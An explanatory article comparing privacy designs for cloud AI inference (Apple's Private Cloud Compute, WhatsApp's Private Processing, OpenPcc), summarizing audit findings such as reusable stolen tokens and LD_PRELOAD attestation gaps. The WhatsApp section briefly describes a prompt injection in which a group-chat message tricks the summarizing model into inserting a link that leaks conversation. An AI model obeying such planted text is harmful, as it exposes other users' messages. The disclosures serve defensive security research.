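Apple tried to shrink its inference server's software, whereas Anthropic's idea was to keep a large inference server away from the decrypted weights. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in June 2024, runs the larger models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs. A device handles simple tasks itself and sends harder ones to PCC.

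PCC is meant to hide users' requests from everyone, including Apple's staff. Servers must decrypt a request before a model can process it, so Apple can't use end-to-end encryption as it does for iMessage. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the technical post that introduced the system, instead sets requirements for the servers. They must use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards. Administrators must have no privileged access, even during an outage. An attacker must not be able to target a specific user without attacking the whole system, and outside researchers must be able to check that Apple keeps these promises.

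### What Apple removed or replaced

To troubleshoot an ordinary server, an engineer logs in remotely, reads the logs, attaches a debugger and perhaps installs another tool. Any of these steps can expose users' data, so Apple left most of these tools out of Private Cloud Compute.

| Ordinary inference server | PCC server |
|---|---|
| General-purpose operating system | Reduced version of the foundations of iOS and macOS |
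| Remote shell and debugger | Neither, and no developer mode |
| General logging | Only log entries and metrics that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance |
| Framework and engine such as PyTorch and vLLM | Apple's own machine-learning stack, built with its Swift language |
| Code that the server compiles or downloads while running | Only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server |
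| Data that stays on disk after a restart | A data volume whose encryption key changes at every restart |

Under the rule about code, a PCC server can't create new executable code, so the measurement covers everything it runs. This avoids the problem with PyTorch and vLLM, which compile GPU code after startup that the measurement doesn't cover.

Apple says it used Swift, which prevents most of the memory errors that occur in C++, for the layers that control inference and distribute the work. This claim doesn't cover the code that does the arithmetic. The server also initially processes each request in a separate address space, so an attacker who takes over that process with a malformed request doesn't immediately gain control of the rest of the server.

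All this makes PCC's software smaller than a standard serving stack, but Apple's post doesn't include a line count, and even a reduced version of iOS is a large program.

Few other companies could do the same. Apple didn't need a framework as broad as PyTorch, because it had to support only its own chips and models and a short list of features such as summarizing text. It also writes the phone's operating system, which can refuse to send data to a server that fails the checks. A cloud provider whose customers bring their own models and code can't cut its software down this far.

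### What the phone checks

A request to PCC goes through these steps:

1. The phone asks for servers that can handle the request, and Apple's load balancer returns a small group of them.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate. Apple issues it only after inspecting the hardware.
3. The phone checks the server's attestation and looks for the measured software in a public log of PCC releases.
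4. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.
5. It sends the request through a relay that another company operates. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Apple but can't read the request. A single-use token shows that the phone is entitled to the service without identifying its owner.
6. One server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

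The log makes it hard for Apple to show researchers one version of the software while running another. Apple can add entries but can't remove one without outsiders noticing. If it built a special version to spy on one person, that person's phone would not use it until Apple had listed it publicly.

The listing contains only a measurement, and Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software. A bad release logged on 1 March could therefore run until 30 May before anyone outside Apple could examine it. The log would still preserve the evidence, which may deter a company that cares about its reputation.

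Apple accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server while it is running. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks at the data centre. PCC also chooses servers for each request without knowing who the user is, which limits the damage if these precautions fail. Suppose PCC had 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 10 of them. A single compromised server could then decrypt about 0.1% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose.

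### What remains closed

Researchers can download PCC's software images and run a slightly modified version on a Mac, in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. According to SecurityWeek, Apple has published the source code of several components, including those that check attestations and filter logs, and offers $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists three types of flaw that qualify: accidental disclosure of data, break-ins through user requests, and attacks that use physical or internal access.

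Apple still keeps most of PCC's source code secret. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) points out that outsiders can't rebuild the software and compare hashes. Apple also removes the symbols, the names of functions and variables that would help an analyst understand a compiled program. A researcher can confirm which program a PCC server runs, but has to work out what it does from machine code. This is much slower than reading source code, so a smaller stack may still take longer to audit per line than PyTorch.

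Apple also designs the chip, certifies the server, writes the software and runs the service, so someone who doesn't trust Apple has no independent manufacturer to vouch for the hardware.

### Flaws in the access tokens

Dittmar and colleagues were the first outsiders to reverse-engineer the part of PCC that runs on users' devices. They confirmed that it broadly follows Apple's published protocol. On macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting ran on the Mac, while summarizing a text or an email used PCC. The Mac didn't notify the user when it contacted the cloud, and it had no setting for using only local models.

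The problems Dittmar and colleagues found concern the tokens. Each device exchanges a long-lived token for batches of single-use ones. The researchers could use a single-use token between two and five times before the service rejected it. They could also combine one Mac's long-lived token with another Mac's single-use tokens, although Apple says in its documentation that the server checks that the two kinds of token belong together.

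The servers also accepted long-lived tokens with an invalid signature. Apple's published source code contains a check for this, but Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, found from the code that a failed check stops the request only if a setting is turned on, and that setting is off by default. Anyone who audits the code therefore also has to know how Apple has configured it.

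Each single-use token comes with a random value that links it to the long-lived token, which could weaken anonymity. Anyone with all three could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple gives all three only to the server that processes the request, which limits the risk to a compromised server.

Zhou and colleagues used the tokens for an attack they call Serpent. A malicious program on the victim's Mac asks for access to the tokens, the victim clicks "Allow", and the program sends them to the attacker. The attacker's own Mac, which had used up its allowance, could then use Apple Intelligence again by drawing on the victim's. Once the attacker had used up the victim's allowance as well, the victim saw only a message that the service was unavailable. Apple's servers couldn't distinguish the attacker from the victim because Apple had separated tokens from identities to protect privacy.

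Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-43509. In macOS 26.2, Apple moved the tokens to a store that only programs with Apple's permission can read. Zhou and colleagues say that an attacker could still get around this, for instance by reading the memory of the program that uses the tokens, and that Apple was working on further patches.

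Serpent steals service rather than data, and neither team reported reading another user's request. But both teams mainly studied the user's device and the tokens, so their work provides little evidence of how well a PCC server would withstand an attack on its inference software.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta has tried to give WhatsApp users similar protection on hardware that anyone can buy. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service that summarizes unread messages or suggests wording without letting Meta or WhatsApp see the messages. The service uses AMD confidential virtual machines and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode.

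The messages take a path similar to the one in Apple's system. A phone sends them through a relay run by the network company Fastly, and another company, Cloudflare, keeps the public log of approved software. A program in one TEE receives the messages and passes them to a model in a second TEE, which writes the summary. A model in a third TEE checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards.

Meta hired two security companies to examine the system before launch and let them publish the results. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in a 12-week review and rated eight of them high severity (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). NCC Group spent 115 person-days and reported 21 findings (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, 2025). Some flaws appear on both lists, so the combined total of distinct flaws is lower than 49.

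Several of the worst flaws involved data that the measurement didn't cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the virtual machine loaded environment variables after the hardware had measured it. Linux's LD_PRELOAD variable makes a program load an extra library when it starts. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked correct. The hypervisor could also supply false hardware-description tables, as in the BadAML attack. Meta now restricts the variables and uses a custom bootloader to check the tables.

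Other flaws were in how the phone checked the attestation:

- It accepted the firmware version that the server's firmware reported about itself. Old firmware with known holes could simply claim to be new. The phone now reads the version from a certificate that AMD has signed.
- The attestation included no random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, then used them to run a fake server indefinitely. Meta now ties each report to a single connection.
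- The phone didn't check that the log's proof for a software image was recent. As Bakos Lang and colleagues explain, an attacker could have kept using an old image with known flaws, which is the "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

Meta also supplied the keys for the relay system, so it could have given one person a unique key and recognized that person's requests. Phones now have to get the keys from a third party.

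Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues that Trail of Bits found and partly fixed four. It left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and published its reasons. NCC Group counted 16 of its 21 findings as fixed. The audits went well, but they also show how much can go wrong in the code around a TEE even when the hardware works as intended. Apple's signing rules would have prevented the LD_PRELOAD attack, because a PCC server can't load a library that Apple hasn't approved.

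NCC Group's review did not cover WhatsApp's open-source and private dependencies, which run inside the TEE, or the services of Fastly and Cloudflare. Parts of Meta's software are also closed, and users have to trust Meta not to hide anything in them. Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the protection against collusion depends largely on the damage to their reputations if anyone found out.

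Physical attacks are a harder problem. NCC Group considered them infeasible as long as the public logs list the identities of Meta's machines, but two months later TEE.fail extracted secrets from an AMD confidential virtual machine. The list doesn't protect against Meta itself, which has physical access to every server on it, and the service is supposed to keep messages secret from Meta.

A TEE also cannot stop the model from misusing the data it receives. Someone in a group chat could write a message that tricks the model into putting a link in another member's summary, and NCC Group found that this could leak part of the conversation.

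### OpenPcc

*OpenPcc* (2026) tries to build an open counterpart to PCC that any company could run. It objects that Apple both operates the service and controls the hardware's root of trust. OpenPcc therefore uses an Intel confidential virtual machine and an Nvidia H100, and an Intel service checks both chips. The user's software checks Intel's signature, the reported settings and the server's public key.

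Between the user and the server is a gateway that forwards encrypted requests and stores recent attestation results. Storing them matters because a full check of both chips takes about two seconds. If 100 requests share one check, the cost per request in milliseconds is

2,032 ÷ 100 + 1.53 = 21.85,

where 1.53 milliseconds is the time the user's software needs to verify the result. With 1,000 requests, the cost falls to 3.6 milliseconds.

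The prototype ran Llama-3 8B in vLLM. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size, the median wait for the first token was 6.73% longer than on an unprotected server, and the median drop in generation speed was 3.78%. The worst delay, 28.9%, came with a single short prompt, which the GPU finishes so quickly that fixed overhead takes up a large share of the total time.

These figures compare OpenPcc with an unprotected server that also has a gateway. That is a fair way to isolate the overhead of confidentiality, but the parts they share were slow. With 64 concurrent requests and 1,024-token prompts, vLLM alone produced 63 tokens a second per request, and the version with a gateway produced 26. The relative overhead of confidential mode would probably look larger with a faster gateway.

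*OpenPcc* compares seven designs in a table and gives only its own design full marks for every property. Two of those marks are based on features that are planned but missing from the prototype. The prototype has no relay, so the gateway can see users' internet addresses. It also has no reproducible image or public log, and it runs on an ordinary Debian system. The paper says that making a complete image reproducible is an unsolved problem at production scale.

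The prototype's checks also have gaps. The user's software accepts an Intel server whose security status is "OutOfDate", although Meta had to tighten its own version check because of known flaws in old firmware. In the design, the user's software compares all published measurements, but the description of the implementation mentions only the hash of the virtual machine's firmware. If the software checks nothing else, an operator could alter vLLM and still pass the checks.

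OpenPcc also argues that attackers can't forge a CPU's report because they can't obtain the necessary keys. TEE.fail had already obtained such a key from a fifth-generation Xeon, the same generation as the CPU in OpenPcc's test server.

OpenPcc does little to reduce the amount of software that must be trusted. Its trusted computing base includes vLLM, PyTorch, Nvidia's partly closed software and a Linux kernel, though OpenPcc claims the base is small enough to audit.

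### Apple's move to Nvidia GPUs

By 2026 Apple, too, was running part of PCC on ordinary hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding tasks would run on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres, with Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Other tasks would stay on Apple's own servers. Apple had also used the technology behind Google's Gemini to build its new models.

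One likely reason for the change is model quality. In tests from December 2025 to March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 16.7% to 22.8% higher than PCC's model on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Apple doesn't cite quality as a reason in its announcement, but it does assign complex reasoning and the use of software tools to the Nvidia machines.

This gives up some of what made the original design unusual, because Nvidia supplies the GPU's firmware and driver, and Google supplies the host. Confidential computing normally tries to exclude the host from the trusted computing base, but side-channel attacks such as TDXRay can get around that. Apple therefore treats the host as part of the trusted computing base and applies its rules on public inspection and administrator access to the host's software as well.

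Apple also keeps a public ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak user data, chips from at least two independent manufacturers must attest to the software. Someone who used the TEE.fail method to steal an Intel key would still have to get a machine onto the ledger and forge evidence from a second manufacturer's chip. This is the strongest published defense against that attack among the systems described here.

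Inside the virtual machine, a separate process handles incoming data, and the server regularly restarts the shared inference software. The keys are in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. An attacker who broke into the inference engine could read the requests it was processing but couldn't easily steal the keys.

Apple said it would phase in the protections during a preview in summer 2026, and would publish all the binaries and update its Security Guide later in the year. In the announcement, Apple doesn't name the inference engine or say how much of its own stack runs on the Nvidia machines, so outsiders can't tell whether the software there is as limited as on Apple's servers.

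App developers can now use PCC too. Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a session for developers, covers apps that send user data either to PCC or to outside models from companies such as Anthropic or Google. PCC's guarantees don't automatically extend to those models.

### Users' requests and model weights

PCC's requirements all concern users' data. Apple owns the models, so it has no reason to hide the weights from itself. Some of the same measures would still make the weights harder to steal, because a server that has no remote shell or general logging and runs only approved code offers few ways to copy a large file.

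Other measures protect only requests. A server can delete a request after a few seconds, but it has to keep the weights in memory for as long as it serves the model. Spreading requests across many servers doesn't protect the weights either. In the earlier example, an intruder on one of 10,000 servers could read 0.1% of requests, but all the weights on that server.

The phone's checks protect the request, but protecting model weights on someone else's hardware also requires key release. Apple's models now run in Google's data centres, and the announcement doesn't describe a key-release procedure for the weights.

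None of WhatsApp's seven published security goals refers to model weights. OpenPcc was tested with Llama-3, whose weights Meta gives away, so the test didn't need a step that releases a key to decrypt them. A company that wanted to run a secret model on OpenPcc would have to add that step, and vLLM would still hold the decrypted weights in memory.
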